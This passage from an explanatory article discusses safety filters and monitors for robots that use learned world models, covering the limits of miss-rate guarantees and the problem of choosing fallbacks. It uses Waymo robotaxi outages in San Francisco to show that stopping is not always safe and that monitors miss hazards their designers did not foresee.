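Even a perfect long-run miss rate would not protect the robot at the next step. A robot could make 800 good predictions on an ordinary floor and then 200 bad ones on a slippery floor, and its miss rate would be exactly 20%. Misses are also likely to come at the worst time, just after conditions change, because the radius depends on past errors and the first large error usually falls outside it. Protecting the robot at the next step would require the further assumption that there is a limit on how quickly errors can grow.

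The full method gives a still weaker bound, because it caps the radius to keep the search away from meaningless latent states. With the settings used on a real robot arm, the theorem bounds the long-run miss rate at 45% in at least 75% of runs. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and say it gives no formal safety guarantee.

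The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. The researchers replayed movements in which the arm had missed the bin while tipping a tomato out of a dustpan. When they jerked the dustpan, both the new filter and UNISafe prevented many failures. When they fed the world model delayed images, the new filter prevented about twice as many failures as the best alternative. In a separate simulated task, UNISafe had the fewest failures after the researchers altered the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its images. However, it often stalled because its fallback could not get back to a familiar situation.

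### Stopping is not always safe

All these filters need a fallback, and a car's is usually to stop. In the braking example, every stationary car that has not reached the obstacle is safe, but only because the failure set contains only collisions with it.

Such a failure set leaves out the obstruction that stopped cars can cause, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. Driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped at intersections after the traffic lights failed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle, and other cars had to swerve around them. The city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*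 (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights.

The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

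Asking for help can work well for one car but fail for a fleet. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute but 60 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Analysing each car separately would not reveal this problem, because it would mean assuming that help is available. Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a technology and law research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving them in a particular order.

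A stopped car does not necessarily stay safe. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

A better fallback for a car might be to pull over where it blocks nobody, but this takes longer than stopping, and the car has to know where such a place is. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray's robot has its safe regions marked in advance and only goes where it can return to one. Any fallback may depend on the same wrong model that triggered it, so a robot that detects a slippery floor may still hit the wall if it brakes as though the floor were dry.

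### Can a monitor detect what nobody foresaw?

Every monitor watches a quantity its designer chose, so it may miss problems the designer did not foresee. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars specific information about power outages. This should help in the next outage, but it does not prepare them for other emergencies. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

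A monitor can watch for the effects of a hazard without knowing its cause. The filter by Lin and colleagues has no description of oil, but it can respond to anything that makes the robot drift. Prediction errors can reveal a wider range of problems, since the same signal revealed both a faster floor and a delayed camera. This approach helps when a hazard affects something the robot measures while there is still time to react. It does not help with a floor that feels firm until it collapses, or with the hidden variables that leave prediction errors at zero while the system becomes unsafe.

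A controller can also be cautious about everything unknown, which requires no list of hazards. This works for unseen space because a laser scanner shows where its view ends, but there is no comparable way to tell where a world model's knowledge ends. Disagreement between networks is used as a substitute, but it failed on the fast floor. Even the rule for unseen space depended on a designer's assumptions about what might be there, and the designer had considered walls but not cyclists.

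A designer can also combine monitors with different weaknesses. UNISafe can reject an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it. Prediction error appears only after the action, but it can reveal a change even when the networks' predictions agree. Using both would catch more problems than using either alone. But both rely on the world model's latent state, so neither can respond to a hazard that the encoder has left out of that state. Covering that case would take a monitor with its own encoder or sensor, and the designer would still have to decide what the sensor should measure.
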